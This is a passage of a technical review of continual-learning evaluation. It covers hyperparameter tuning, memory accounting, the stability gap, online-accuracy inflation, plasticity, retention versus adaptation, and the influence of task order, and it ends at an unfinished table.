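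RanPAC had a different problem. Its accuracy varied widely between class orders, which a mean over orders partly hides. With settings tuned on ImageNet-R, it averaged 73.7% on birds over five orders of 20 tasks, with a standard deviation of 31.5 points. Four runs at about 89% and one at about 11% would produce these figures. Lai and colleagues had found RanPAC stable on six CIFAR-100 classes, but it was not stable here.

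Tuning on more similar data does not always give better results. When Cha and Cho tested the networks trained from scratch on ImageNet classes in six tasks, settings tuned on CIFAR-100 did better than settings tuned on other ImageNet classes for all eight methods with complete results. The CIFAR-100 search may just have found better combinations of settings.

*Hyperparameter Selection in Continual Learning* compared several ways of tuning, including the usual one over the whole stream, and found that on common benchmarks none consistently beat tuning on the first task alone. Developers can do this in practice because the first task's data arrive before the rest. The finding is compatible with EASE's collapse, because the first task's images usually resemble the later ones, whereas bird images do not resemble ImageNet-R. On the common benchmarks, knowing the later tasks seems to help little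 once the developer has suitable data to tune on. This may not hold for a stream whose later tasks differ more from the first.

The two-phase protocol doesn't test that case either. Cha and Cho kept the number of tasks and classes the same in both phases, so their results only cover new data in the same format. They left unpredictable sequences to future work, arguing that real users can usually predict something about the sequence.

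### Nineteen methods without the usual conveniences

Li and colleagues used LibContinual, the software library they released in December 2025, to rerun 19 methods in one framework. They began with each method's original settings, and most results came within two percentage points of the published ones. This doesn't contradict Cha and Cho, because a score can be reproducible on the benchmark where the method was tuned and still be a poor guide to how the method performs on another dataset.

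Li and colleagues then replaced the repeated passes over each task with a single pass, in batches of ten examples. On CIFAR-100, WA fell from 51.6% to 9.5%, and iCaRL's accuracy averaged over stages fell from 63.7% to 19.7%. Methods with a frozen pre-trained network changed much less. DualPrompt fell from 83.2% to 76.2% and RanPAC from 91.8% to 88.1%, while MoE-Adapter4CL, which routes images to small added modules called experts, rose from 78.9% to 79.4%.

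Li and colleagues attribute collapses like WA's 42-point loss mainly to poor fitting, because 5,000 updates are few for a network that starts from random weights, so it would be a mistake to read the loss as extra forgetting. A control with one pass over the same data in shuffled order would show how much accuracy the network loses without any shift. Lee and Storkey's experiments, described in the previous section, suggest that this loss can be large.

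Another test changed which classes share a task. It used five datasets of ten classes each: CIFAR-10, two sets of digits, one of letters and one of clothing. In the coherent version, each task was one dataset. The mixed version split all 50 classes among the tasks at random, so a task might contain a handwritten 7, a dog and an aeroplane. The table groups the results by family, and its last two columns give the change in final accuracy, in percentage points, from coherent to mixed tasks.

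| Family | Single pass, CIFAR-100 | Mean change | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties for change | 5–9% | +8.8 | +2.5 to +15.1 |
| Replay | 6–41% | −6.0 | −17.2 to +0.6 |
| Constrained updates | 13% | −6.8 | −7.4 to −6.2 |
| Adapted pre-trained features | 72–88% | −18.1 | −29.1 to −7.5 |
| Task-specific parameters | 13–83% | +0.3 | −26.5 to +23.8 |

The family means can obscure large differences between methods. In the last family, InfLoRA lost 26.5 points while MoE-Adapter4CL gained 23.8, so the mean of nearly zero describes neither. Li and colleagues suggest that MoE-Adapter4CL benefits because it can send unrelated classes in the same task to different experts. The penalty methods improved but still performed poorly, with EWC reaching only 28.7%.

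Prompt methods lost between 16 and 21 points. Li and colleagues explain that a prompt trained for one task has to serve unrelated classes at once and ends up as a bad compromise. Mixing the datasets may also make it harder to select the right prompt. When each task is a separate dataset, an image's appearance reveals which task it came from. In the mixed version, clothing appears in several tasks, so an image of clothing no longer identifies its task.

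RanPAC dropped the most, from 87.1% to 58.0%, and Li and colleagues' explanation is less convincing here. They blame its fixed random projection, a layer of random weights that expands the features, for failing to separate unrelated classes in one task. But by the end, RanPAC has to separate the same 50 classes in both versions, with the same kind of projection. The difference seems more likely to come from what RanPAC learned from its first task or from some detail of the implementation.

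It is also doubtful how far this test counts against the standard benchmarks. Li and colleagues argue that benchmarks almost always group related classes into tasks, which makes them too easy. But Split CIFAR-100 and Split ImageNet-R usually assign classes to tasks at random, though each benchmark's classes all come from one dataset. The 29-point loss is relative to a benchmark made of five separate datasets, so it can't be subtracted from RanPAC's score on CIFAR-100.

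### A fair count of memory

Papers often describe a replay method's memory as a number of images and give little detail about what other methods store. Li and colleagues convert all of this storage into bytes. A 32 × 32 pixel colour image takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 bytes, and each parameter or feature value takes four.

Consider three constructed learners on CIFAR-100. The first keeps 2,000 images and a copy of its old network, as iCaRL does, and uses a small network of 472,756 parameters. The second uses a frozen vision transformer with about 86 million parameters, which turns each image into 768 numbers, and it keeps those numbers for 2,000 images. The third uses the same transformer and adds 400,000 parameters for each of ten tasks. These are the costs in megabytes:

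| | Stored images | Stored features | Added parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images or features | 6.1 | 6.1 | – |
| Copy of old network | 1.9 | – | – |
| Modules for ten tasks | – | – | 16.0 |
| Separate final classifier | – | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| **Additional memory** | **8.0** | **6.5** | **16.3** |
| Working network | 1.9 | 344 | 344 |
| **Total** | **9.9** | **350** | **360** |

The experimenter could compare the three learners at the same additional memory by raising the budgets of the first two to 16.3 MB. The first could then keep about 4,700 images and the second about 5,200 sets of features. Scores obtained with 2,000 of each would understate how well both learners perform at that budget.

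The result depends on the size of the images and the length of the stream. At this image size, storing features saves no space, because 768 numbers take as many bytes as the picture. With images of 224 by 224 pixels, the 2,000 pictures would take 301 MB, while the features would still take 6.1 MB. Over twenty tasks, the third learner's modules would grow to 32 MB, while the other two memories could stay the same size. EWC stores no examples, but its importance estimates and old parameter values take 3.8 MB for the small network.

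Whether the memory figure should include the working network depends on the use. If a phone already holds the transformer for other purposes, the additional memory is the right figure. But if the device has room for only 50 MB in total, the working network counts too, and only the first learner fits. Li and colleagues set their budgets by additional memory, which makes methods with large pre-trained networks appear to use little memory.

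Under those budgets, iCaRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. But 100 MB holds roughly 30,000 of the dataset's 50,000 training images, so training with that budget is close to ordinary training on all the data. On CIFAR-100, RanPAC reached 90.6% with 16.0 MB and CODA-Prompt reached 83.8% with 15.7 MB. A larger budget can also add very little accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, RanPAC went from 88.3% to 89.6% when its memory grew from 16 to 439 MB.

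One of their main examples of waste is unreliable, though. They write that L2P uses over 440 MB and still loses to CODA-Prompt, but their own breakdown of L2P's memory totals 0.49 MB. Prompts take up 0.18 MB, and the remaining 0.31 MB is what a classifier for 100 classes would need. The larger figure may include the frozen network. If so, comparing it with CODA-Prompt's 15.7 MB is unfair, because CODA-Prompt uses the same kind of frozen network.

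Computing time needs a separate limit. In Cha and Cho's tests, BiC, BEEF and MEMO took at least as long to train as DER and were no more accurate. However, DER's parameter count grows in proportion to the number of tasks. A table listing only accuracy would omit both the training times and this growth in model size.

### What the starting model already knows

A frozen pre-trained network can do well on a benchmark with almost no learning. Let f(x) be the list of numbers that the network produces for image x. For each class c, the system stores the average over the class's n training images, called a prototype:

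p = (1/n) · Σ f(x), over the training images x of class c

The classifier assigns a new image to the class with the nearest prototype. Each prototype is an average that needs only a running sum and a count, so one pass over the data is enough, and prototypes for 100 classes take 0.3 MB. Adding a class doesn't change the old prototypes. Accuracy on old classes can still fall, for example if a wolf class is added and its prototype is closer to some husky images than the husky prototype is.

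How well this works depends on whether pre-training has already separated the classes. ImageNet pre-training helps on ImageNet-R and probably helps even more on Tiny ImageNet, which consists of downsized ImageNet photographs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that prompt methods may succeed more because of the frozen network than because of the prompts.

ADAM (not the optimiser of that name) is a simple method, the oldest of the three prototype-based classifiers that Cha and Cho tested. With settings tuned on one half of the bird species, it scored 86.0% on the other half over 20 tasks, while the three prompt methods scored between 54% and 60%. On ImageNet-R, the prompt methods scored within 3 points of ADAM over ten tasks, but none beat it.

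*RanDumb*, a 2024 paper by Prabhu and colleagues, replaced learned features with a random transformation of raw pixels, chosen before any data arrived, and trained only a linear classifier on the result. On standard single-pass benchmarks, this beat networks that learned their features continually. With a pre-trained network, training only a linear classifier outperformed most methods that tuned prompts or the network itself.

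The first of these results is weaker evidence against continual learning in general than it sounds, because networks trained from scratch in a single pass are easy to beat. In LibContinual's results, most of them scored below 25% on CIFAR-100, while WA exceeded 50% when it could train on each task many times. A random transformation that beats the single-pass networks might well do worse than networks trained over many passes.

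The answer is less clear for pre-trained models, but adaptation sometimes helps. On the second half of ImageNet-R, with settings tuned on the first half, EASE beat ADAM by 5.5 points and RanPAC beat ADAM by 7.9. RanPAC's result is weak evidence for elaborate methods, however, because it uses a fixed random projection and prototypes, which is close to the simple recipe. EASE lost its advantage when the settings were tuned on images of birds. A paper that reports 78% for a new method should therefore also report the accuracy of the same frozen network with a simple classifier, since only the difference can be credited to the method. Tests of language-model agents similarly have to separate learning from prior ability.

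A simple classifier on a frozen network that scores 90% may still be very useful to someone who wants to recognise new products. But that score is weak evidence of how the system will handle images that pre-training did not cover. Results on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because ImageNet classifiers get them wrong, give some indication. In Cha and Cho's ten-task tests, with settings tuned on bird images, RanPAC scored 79.6% on ImageNet-R and 66.1% on ImageNet-A, while L2P scored 71.9% and 45.1%.

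### Reasons to keep fixed benchmarks

With a fixed benchmark and known settings, testing one method in one format takes a handful of runs, whereas the two-phase protocol takes 150 for tuning and five for evaluation. Cha and Cho needed more than 8,000 experiments in all, and requiring work on that scale would exclude many research groups. Fixed tests also let others check a result, as Li and colleagues did for 19 methods, and let a researcher who changes one component attribute a change in the score to it.

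A shared pre-trained network can serve the same purpose. All six methods in the comparison on ImageNet-R and birds started from the same network, so prior knowledge alone can't explain why RanPAC beat L2P. That knowledge may raise all six scores without changing their order. But a method could rank higher because it happens to suit that network, which repeating the comparison with a second starting network would reveal.

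This defence fails when the starting networks differ. In LibContinual's single-pass test on ImageNet-R, MoE-Adapter4CL and RAPF had the two highest scores, 86.6% and 79.5%. Li and colleagues treat the 24-point gap between MoE-Adapter4CL and DualPrompt as a sign of differences in robustness and flexibility. But MoE-Adapter4CL and RAPF both start from CLIP, an image-and-text model, while the other pre-trained methods near the top start from an ordinary vision transformer. On CIFAR-100, the two CLIP-based methods ranked in the lower half of these pre-trained methods. The gap on ImageNet-R could come largely from what CLIP had already learned about paintings and sketches. Rerunning DualPrompt on CLIP's image network would help test this.

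## Measuring forgetting and adaptation around a change

After fixing the stream and the method's settings, the experimenter decides when to test the learner and on what. The accuracy matrix records tests only at the end of each task, so it omits the period just after a change, when errors are most likely.

Two hypothetical learners each finish one task with 90% accuracy and then train on a second task for 1,000 updates. The table gives their accuracy on the first task, in percent.

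| Updates since the change | Learner C | Learner D |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 10 | 40 | 84 |
| 20 | 35 | 82 |
| 50 | 55 | 80 |
| 100 | 70 | 80 |
| 200 | 80 | 81 |
| 500 | 84 | 82 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 82 |

If C ends with 88% on the new task and D with 86%, C has the higher average final accuracy, at 86.5% compared with 84.0% for D. But C's minimum accuracy on the old task is 35%, and D's is 80%. Averaged over all 1,000 updates (with straight lines between the points), accuracy on the old task is 79.9% for C and 81.6% for D. If the next change came after 100 updates, these averages would be 55.0% and 81.3%.

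Recovery time is the number of updates until accuracy returns to a chosen level. For a level of 80%, C takes 200 updates, while D never drops below it. For a level of 85%, C takes 1,000 updates and D does not recover. A recovery time therefore means little unless the experimenter also reports the level.

### The stability gap

De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022), in *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, tested learners after every single update and found that C's pattern is common. They call it the stability gap, a sharp drop on earlier tasks just after a new one begins, followed by partial or full recovery. To measure it, they take the lowest accuracy that each earlier task reaches after the learner has finished it, and average these minimums:

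min-ACC = (1/(k−1)) · Σᵢ minₙ A(i, n), over earlier tasks i from 1 to k−1

where A(i, n) is the accuracy on task i after update n, and k is the current task. Worst-case accuracy then adds the accuracy on the current task:

WC-ACC = (1/k) · A(k, now) + (1 − 1/k) · min-ACC

For C this gives ½ · 88 + ½ · 35 = 61.5%, and for D 83.0%, which reverses their ranking.

Their most striking result comes from experience replay on Split-MiniImagenet, which divides 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks. Across tasks, final accuracy averaged 32.9%, but minimum accuracy averaged 0.5%, below the 1% expected from guessing. The largest drop in accuracy within ten consecutive tests averaged 56.6 percentage points.

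Different tasks can reach their lowest points at different times, so the 0.5% average minimum does not mean that the learner lost everything at once. A minimum over thousands of tests also reflects some sampling noise, and more frequent testing tends to lower the minimum. Testing every 1,000 updates instead of every update still gave an average minimum of 3.6%, so testing far less often would have revealed most of the difference between the minimum and the final score.

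De Lange and colleagues also varied the size of the shift. They used replay to train a model on three tasks of handwritten digits, rotating the images further by a fixed angle in each new task. Raising the angle from 10 to 80 degrees lowered average final accuracy by 6.6 points, but it lowered average minimum accuracy by 25.1 points, from 94.3% to 69.2%. Final accuracy understated how much the larger shift disrupted performance during training.

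How much the stability gap matters depends on whether people use the model while it is learning. If a company updates its model offline and releases only the finished version, users never encounter the gap, and the end-of-task score is the right measure. If a system answers questions while it learns, its users will encounter the extra errors. De Lange and colleagues add that someone who controls part of the data stream could deliberately cause these drops in performance.

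### Why accuracy drops and then recovers

Most methods combine two forces, which De Lange and colleagues write as

∇L = α · ∇L(new task) + (1 − α) · ∇L(old tasks)

where ∇ is the gradient that drives each update. Just after a change, the second term is close to zero. With replay, the network has already fitted the stored examples, so they produce almost no gradient. EWC's penalty grows with the distance from the old parameter values, and at the first update that distance is zero. LwF compares the network's responses with those of its earlier self, and at first they are identical. The early updates therefore follow the new task almost alone. Only after they have done some damage does the protective term become large enough to reverse it.

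Loss on an old task can rise temporarily even when the learner has full access to that task throughout training. Consider a network with two parameters, u and v. Let the loss on the old task be ½(u − v)² and the loss on the new task ½(u − 1)². Training starts at u = v = 0, where the old loss is zero, and each update moves the parameters against the gradient of the summed losses, with a step size of one half. The first update changes only u, to 0.5, because the old task has no gradient yet, and the old loss rises from 0 to 0.125. The second update changes only v, to 0.25, and the old loss falls to 0.031. Training eventually reaches u = v = 1, where both losses are zero. A straight path from start to finish would have kept the old loss at zero.

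Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern in agents that learn from rewards. Their agents balanced a pole in three successive tasks. The physics and rewards stayed the same, but each task described the pole's state with a different rotated or reflected set of four numbers, plus a task label. After every change, the agents kept training on all the tasks so far in equal proportions. The researchers ran four algorithms with 50 random seeds each and tested them every 15 steps early in each task. For all four algorithms, performance on earlier tasks dropped sharply after at least one change, then recovered partly or completely.

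They also moved the parameters in a straight line from their values before a change to their values after training on the new task. For the two versions of soft actor-critic, returns on the first task stayed close to their earlier level along this line, although they had dropped during training. For the other two algorithms, returns also dropped along the line, so there is not always a straight path that preserves them. The tasks are tiny, but the experiment shows that returns on an old task can drop even when its data is still available.

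This explanation does not fully account for GEM, which blocks any step that would raise the loss on stored examples. Because GEM limits the direction of each update, a small gradient on old tasks should not weaken its protection. Yet on Split MNIST it had a larger stability gap than plain replay, and De Lange and colleagues leave the reason open.

### Remedies for the gap

If the early updates cause the forgetting, one remedy is to restrain them. *STABLE* (2026) replaces the standard Adam optimiser with one that pulls the parameters back more strongly after a task switch. With this optimiser, simple fine-tuning methods became competitive with methods designed for continual learning. *STABLE* interprets this result as a sign that instability at task boundaries is a major source of forgetting in the settings tested.

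By contrast, *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training* (2025) reports a method that reduced the stability gap but did not improve final performance. The method temporarily makes a network's units more responsive at task boundaries, by an amount that depends on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The two results are compatible because a learner under joint training still has all the old data and can relearn what it lost, so preventing the drop helps only until it recovers. A learner without the old data may never recover.

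A third approach introduces the new objective gradually. Patil, Lobacheva and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift*, train on a mixture of the old loss and the new one:

J = (1 − α) · J(old) + α · J(new), with α = min(k/τ, 1)

where k counts updates since the change and τ is the length of the transition. After τ updates, the old loss no longer has any weight. In their continual image tests, the old loss came from a single stored batch. They report that smoothing reduced the collapse after task switches and improved accuracy on the new task.

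How much smoothing helps depends heavily on the length of the transition. In the two-parameter example, plain training on the new task leaves the old loss at 0.50. Smoothing over 4 updates leaves it at 0.44, hardly better, because v can't catch up with u in so few updates. Smoothing over 100 updates keeps it below 0.01 throughout, but a developer who doesn't know when the next change will come can't be sure of having time for 100 updates. A transition can also be too long. Patil and colleagues warn that keeping the old loss active for the whole task can prevent the model from specialising.

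### Scoring the next item of a stream

For streams with no declared tasks, researchers often use online accuracy. The learner predicts each new item's label before training on it, and the experimenter averages the results over the stream. Testing continuously seems to avoid the problem with the accuracy matrix, but a learner can score well by copying the previous label, because neighbouring items often share one.

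Suppose tourists upload photographs of landmarks in bursts of five, each burst showing one landmark chosen at random from 10,000. A program that ignores the pictures and repeats the last label it was given is right on four photographs out of five, or 80%. If we instead test it on the photograph five places further on, which always belongs to another burst, it is almost never right. A model that recognises 40% of the landmarks scores 40% on both tests.

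In 2023, *Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning*, by Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, reported this effect in two large image collections ordered by upload time. CGLM has 10,788 landmark classes. CLOC has 39 million photographs, and the learner must identify which of about 700 regions each was taken in. A "blind" classifier that repeated the last label without seeing any images scored about 50% on CGLM, where random guessing scores 0.01%. On CLOC, choosing the most common of the last ten labels scored 17%.

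They then built OverAdapt, a network designed to exploit these repeats. It starts from a large pre-trained model and trains only the final layer, always on the most recent data. The table compares it with two variants. The retention columns give the final model's accuracy on test images from the whole stream. They call this backward transfer, though it is an accuracy, not a change in accuracy.

| Training | Online, CGLM | Online, CLOC | Retention, CGLM | Retention, CLOC |
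|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent data, final layer only (OverAdapt) | 82% | 27% | 5% | 1% |
| Recent data, whole network | 78% | 24% | 7% | 1% |
| Random past data, whole network | 34% | 14% | 42% | 18% |

OverAdapt beat the best earlier method on CGLM by more than 30 points in online accuracy, although by the end it had forgotten nearly everything. It also started from a better pre-trained model than the other methods, but this seems to have mattered little, because a network with ordinary ImageNet pre-training (second row) did almost as well with recent data.

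Their remedy, near-future accuracy, tests the learner on an item S places beyond the next one. They choose the smallest S at which the blind classifier does no better than chance, so that the data change as little as possible in between. S was 256 images for CGLM and 16,384 for CLOC. On CGLM, the variants trained on recent data lost about 70 points under the new measure, while those trained on random past data scored about the same as before and moved well ahead of them.

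Copying the previous label is legitimate if that label arrives before the next photograph, because an operator can use it too, and online accuracy then measures something useful. In many applications, labels arrive late or never, so a score that depends on them is far too high. Reporting the blind classifier's score next to the learner's would let readers judge how much copying could contribute.

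Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retention and adaptation go together, since methods that reuse old data also did best on near-future items. Their main comparison covers only five methods, all with unlimited storage. The methods' ranking also depended on computing time. A replay method with a cosine-based final layer led on CGLM with 38% at ten updates per step, but a nearest-neighbour classifier on frozen features led with 29% at one update per batch.

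### Testing on the same period as training

Testing a model on data from its training period also inflates its score whenever the classes keep changing. Suppose a model trained on photographs from 2010 scores 80% on other photographs from 2010 and 74% on photographs from 2011. A benchmark that draws its test set from 2010 would report 80%, six points higher than the score the model's users would get in 2011.

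Data with reliable dates make it possible to check for this. For *The CLEAR Benchmark*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2022) selected photographs from a large public collection, all taken between 2004 and 2014. They used models such as CLIP to find candidates for each class, then paid workers to remove errors. CLEAR was the first continual image-classification benchmark in which the appearance of everyday things changes naturally over a decade. An experimenter can train on one period and test on the next, which is closer to how people use a deployed model.

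However, the inflation may be small. In Ashrafee and colleagues' test on CLEAR-10, a gap of roughly eight years lowered plain replay's score by only 0.7 points, although a stronger network might have dropped further. On slowly changing photographs like these, the choice of test period may matter much less than copied labels did on CGLM.

### Forgetting and slow relearning

A low score on an old task can mean that the network has lost what it learned, or that it has kept most of it and can recover with a little retraining. Suppose two networks both score 10% on an old task, and so have the same entry in the accuracy matrix. After training on five labelled examples, the first reaches 70% and the second 25%. If a network that never learned the task also reaches 25% after five examples, the first network had retained a lot and the second nothing useful.

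Inamdar, Milenia and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning with Few-Shot Adaptation*, using sequences of up to 20 tasks made from handwritten digits and CIFAR-100. They saved a copy of each network after every task, trained the copy briefly on 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 examples of one task, and measured its accuracy on that task. They did this for every past and future task.

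Without reminders, networks trained with no protection against forgetting were often close to chance on old tasks, while networks trained with replay did much better. After five examples, the unprotected networks recovered most of the lost accuracy and came close to replay. Accuracy rose much less on tasks the network had not yet learned, so the recovery was not just due to the old tasks being easy to learn. On some task sequences, one or two examples per class improved accuracy substantially.

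Inamdar and colleagues suggest that a developer may therefore be able to skip replay during training and instead give the model a few examples when an old task returns. The developer must then know that the task has returned and have labelled examples ready. The examples also adapt the network to only one task at a time. A hospital that sees old and new diseases in no particular order would need the model to have all its skills at once, so the ordinary score, measured without such examples, would be a better guide. The score after five examples is probably more informative for a robot that spends a month in one warehouse and then goes back to another.

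They also propose a measure of how quickly a network adapts. Its printed formula can exceed 1, although it is meant to stay between 0 and 1, but the description implies this version:

SAUCE = (average loss over the shots − lowest loss) / (highest loss − lowest loss)

where a shot is one added example, and a lower value means faster adaptation. Take three constructed networks, with losses after 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 examples.

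| Network | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | SAUCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.13 |
| Slow | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Stuck | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0.05 |

SAUCE separates the fast network from the slow one, even though both start and finish at the same losses. But the network that learns almost nothing gets the best value, because it learns what little it does from the first example. Inamdar and colleagues found that replay methods had high accuracy after a few examples but worse SAUCE values than plain training. Someone choosing a method should look at the accuracies first and treat SAUCE as a supplement.

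### Losing the ability to learn

A network can keep all its old skills and still become worse at learning new ones. Suppose a freshly initialised network, trained on any single task from a long sequence, reaches 80% on that task, while a network trained on the tasks in order reaches 80% on the first, 78% on the fiftieth and 65% on the five-hundredth. The second network is losing plasticity, whether or not it forgets earlier tasks.

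Much recent work on this problem builds on *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare et al., *Nature*, 2024). That paper treats loss of plasticity as a decline in the ability to learn over the course of training, separate from the loss of earlier knowledge, and *On the Stability of Growth in Structural Plasticity* (Lillo and Cheney, 2026) does the same. The usual benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting this decline because it takes hundreds of tasks to develop and they include only about ten.

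Even in short sequences, the usual measure, accuracy just after learning a task, can miss a decline in plasticity. Inamdar and colleagues found that this accuracy was about the same for all the methods they compared, which would suggest equal plasticity. But the methods differed clearly after only ten examples of a future task. EWC did worse and worse after the first few tasks of the 20-task sequences, while plain training and replay improved slightly. A full training run gives a network enough data and time to make up for a slow start, so accuracy at the end doesn't reveal it.

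EWC's penalties hold more and more of the network in place, which explains its decline. Plain training, which has no such penalties, showed no decline over 20 tasks. That result is consistent with the work on long sequences, because 20 tasks may be too few for a decline to develop.

Adding new units to a network may not help it adapt quickly to a change. Lillo and Cheney activated unused units step by step during training on CIFAR-100. The new units soon responded to images about as strongly as the old ones, but they received much weaker gradients, so they learned slowly. Adding units more often within the same training budget made the problem worse. In continual-learning tests, growth was most competitive when the new units had enough time to become useful before the next change. A benchmark with long tasks can therefore make a growing network look better prepared for rapid change than it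 is.

The same experiments show why it helps to control forgetting before comparing plasticity. On Split MNIST without task labels, growing, shrinking and fixed networks all fell to near-chance accuracy, so no difference between them was visible. Lillo and Cheney could compare the architectures only after adding a small replay memory, and they then found no consistent difference on this simple dataset.

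### When old knowledge is worth keeping

So far, this section has treated worse performance on old tasks as a drawback. Lanzillota, Samiei and colleagues (2026), in *To Retain or to Adapt?*, question this for systems that only have to do well on the data arriving now. They compare two extremes. A joint learner trains on a mixture of all the data so far, as replay with unlimited memory would. A fresh learner restarts from new random parameters at each task and trains only on that task. Both use the same number of updates and the same batch size.

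The score is the average error on the current task over the whole of training, including the bad early updates. The value of retention for a task, which they call transfer efficiency, is the fresh learner's error minus the joint learner's. It splits exactly into two parts:

T = −I + (δ_fresh − δ_joint)

The term I is the task's instability, which is how much worse the joint learner is than the fresh learner on the current task once both have finished learning. It is positive when training on old data keeps the joint learner from the best solution for the current task. Each δ is a learner's transient error, the average extra error it makes before it reaches its final level. The fresh learner's δ is usually larger because it starts from scratch.

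Transient error matters less in a longer task, because the learner spreads the cost of starting over more updates. Instability does not shrink in this way. If it is positive on average, there is a critical task duration beyond which starting afresh is better:

N* = (Δ_fresh − Δ_joint) / I

where Δ is the extra error added up over all the updates in a task, and I is now the average instability over the tasks. Suppose that Δ is 300 for the fresh learner and 60 for the joint one, and that I is 0.08. Then N* is 240 / 0.08 = 3,000 updates. With tasks of 1,500 updates, T is −0.08 + 0.16 = +0.08, so retention reduces the error by 8 points. With tasks of 6,000 updates, T is −0.08 + 0.04 = −0.04, and retention increases it by 4 points.

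To control the degree of instability, Lanzillota and colleagues modified CIFAR-10 in two ways. Permuted-CIFAR scrambles the pixels in a central square 16, 24 or 32 pixels wide and keeps the labels. Shuffled-CIFAR keeps the images but randomly reassigns the labels of some training examples, at three levels of severity. Shuffled labels should harm a joint learner more, because the same image can have different correct labels in different tasks, and the measured instability was higher. In both benchmarks, larger changes reduced the value of retention at every task length. Longer tasks also reduced it, roughly in proportion to 1/N, as the equation predicts.

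They then tested more natural streams, measuring average accuracy during training. On a sequence of five unrelated image datasets, the fresh learner averaged 47.0% and the joint learner 43.0%. On ten robot-arm tasks, the fresh learner succeeded 51% of the time and the joint learner 27%. On CLEAR, whose photographs change slowly, the joint learner was far ahead, but its lead shrank as the tasks grew longer.

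| Updates per task on CLEAR | Fresh learner | Joint learner | Lead of joint learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 46.5% | 68.1% | 21.6 points |
| 6,000 | 56.2% | 71.3% | 15.1 points |
| 9,000 | 61.0% | 72.0% | 11.0 points |
| 12,000 | 64.1% | 73.2% | 9.1 points |

The lead shrinks as predicted, but more slowly than 1/N. A 1/N decline from the first row would leave a lead of 5.4 points at 12,000 updates. The decline is probably slower because the fresh learner had not finished learning in the shorter tasks, and the 1/N rule applies only once it has. None of the three natural streams shows retention changing from helpful to harmful. On CLEAR, instability was close to zero, so no such change was expected. On the other two, retention was already harmful at the shortest task length tested. The critical duration is well supported mathematically, but these streams did not test it directly.

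The fresh learner is also an unusual baseline, since few developers would throw away a trained network when the data change. A more natural baseline is a network that continues training on the new data alone. Lanzillota and colleagues leave that comparison to future work. Without it, we can't tell how much of the joint learner's lead on CLEAR comes from replaying old photographs and how much from starting with a trained network.

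Between the two extremes, a learner can train on only the last few tasks. For a simple mathematical model with quadratic losses, Lanzillota and colleagues derive how many tasks it should keep. If the tasks stay within a fixed range, it should keep them all. If they move steadily in one direction, it should keep only the current one. If they wander at random, the best number lies in between and depends on how long each task lasts. In one simulation, the best number was 173 when each task lasted a single update, 17 when each lasted 10, 2 at 100 and 1 at 1,000.

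This helps to reconcile the theory with the near-future results. A photograph of the Eiffel Tower remains a correct example however much the rest of the stream changes, so old data on landmarks remain useful. In Shuffled-CIFAR, some old labels are wrong for the present task, and training on them is harmful, much as stale beliefs can be in a language-model agent. The standard benchmarks have no concept drift, so they contain only old data that are still correct.

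Forgetting can still be harmful. Lanzillota and colleagues use a score that counts old tasks only if they help with the current one, but they say retention remains the right standard where memory matters for its own sake. The hospital has to be able to diagnose last year's diseases even if no patient has one today. A shop that predicts this week's sales might reasonably forget last year's patterns, particularly if it could relearn them from a few examples when the season returned.

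## Telling a better method from a lucky order

When one continual-learning method beats another, the cause may be a better method, a favourable task order or luck in training. The enumeration of six-class sequences by Lai and colleagues could not separate order from luck, because it had only one score per sequence. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Influence of Task Order in Continual Learning?*, trained every algorithm three times on every order, which makes it possible to estimate each contribution. (They are not the team behind LibContinual.)

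Their networks predict where a vehicle will be a short time later, which a self-driving car needs in order to plan its own path. Each network predicts several endpoints, and the error is the distance in metres from the true endpoint to the nearest prediction. The miss rate is the percentage of cases in which even the nearest prediction falls outside a set tolerance. Each of the four tasks covers one kind of road layout.

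| Task | Layout | Recorded trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| A | Urban merging, one German site | 5,378 |
| B | Highway merging, China | 50,905 |
| C | Intersections, United States | 134,269 |
| D | Roundabouts, three countries | 103,540 |

The four algorithms are plain fine-tuning and three methods that store 2,000 trajectories. Dark experience replay, from Buzzega and colleagues, replays stored examples together with the network's earlier outputs. SyReM replays the stored examples most similar to the current ones and blocks updates that would raise the average loss on its memory. GSM keeps a separate share of memory for each past task and constrains updates separately for each share. Running each algorithm three times on each of the 24 orders gave 288 runs.

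### An average over stated orders

Any average score depends on which orders go into it and how much each one counts. Li and colleagues write the expected score of algorithm a as

μ(a) = Σₒ q(o) · E[Z(o, a)]

where q(o) is the probability of order o and E[Z(o, a)] is the algorithm's expected score on that order, averaged over chance in training. Someone who runs a single order is implicitly giving it a probability of 1.

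Suppose algorithm X has an error of 1.0 m on one task order and 2.0 m on another, while Y has an error of 1.4 m on both. If the orders are equally likely, Y has the lower average error, 1.4 m compared with 1.5 m for X. If the first order occurs 80% of the time, X has the lower average, 1.2 m compared with 1.4 m for Y. Each ranking is correct for its distribution of orders, so readers need to know that distribution to use the ranking.

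The variance of the score splits into two parts:

Var(Z) = E[Var(Z | o)] + Var(E[Z | o])

The first part is training chance, the variation between runs on the same order. The second is the variation between the expected scores of different orders. If X's runs give 0.9 and 1.1 m on the first order and 1.9 and 2.1 m on the second, the two parts are 0.01 and 0.25 m², so order accounts for 96% of the variance. Repeating the first order with a hundred random seeds would measure only the first part.

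To compare several algorithms at once, Li and colleagues divided the total variation into four parts: task order, chance in training, the average difference between algorithms, and the interaction between algorithm and order, which is large if different algorithms do well on different orders. The figures in the table are percentages of the total variation. Current-task error is the error on each task just after the network has learned it, averaged over the tasks.

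| Measure | Order | Of which, first task | Algorithm | Interaction | Training chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
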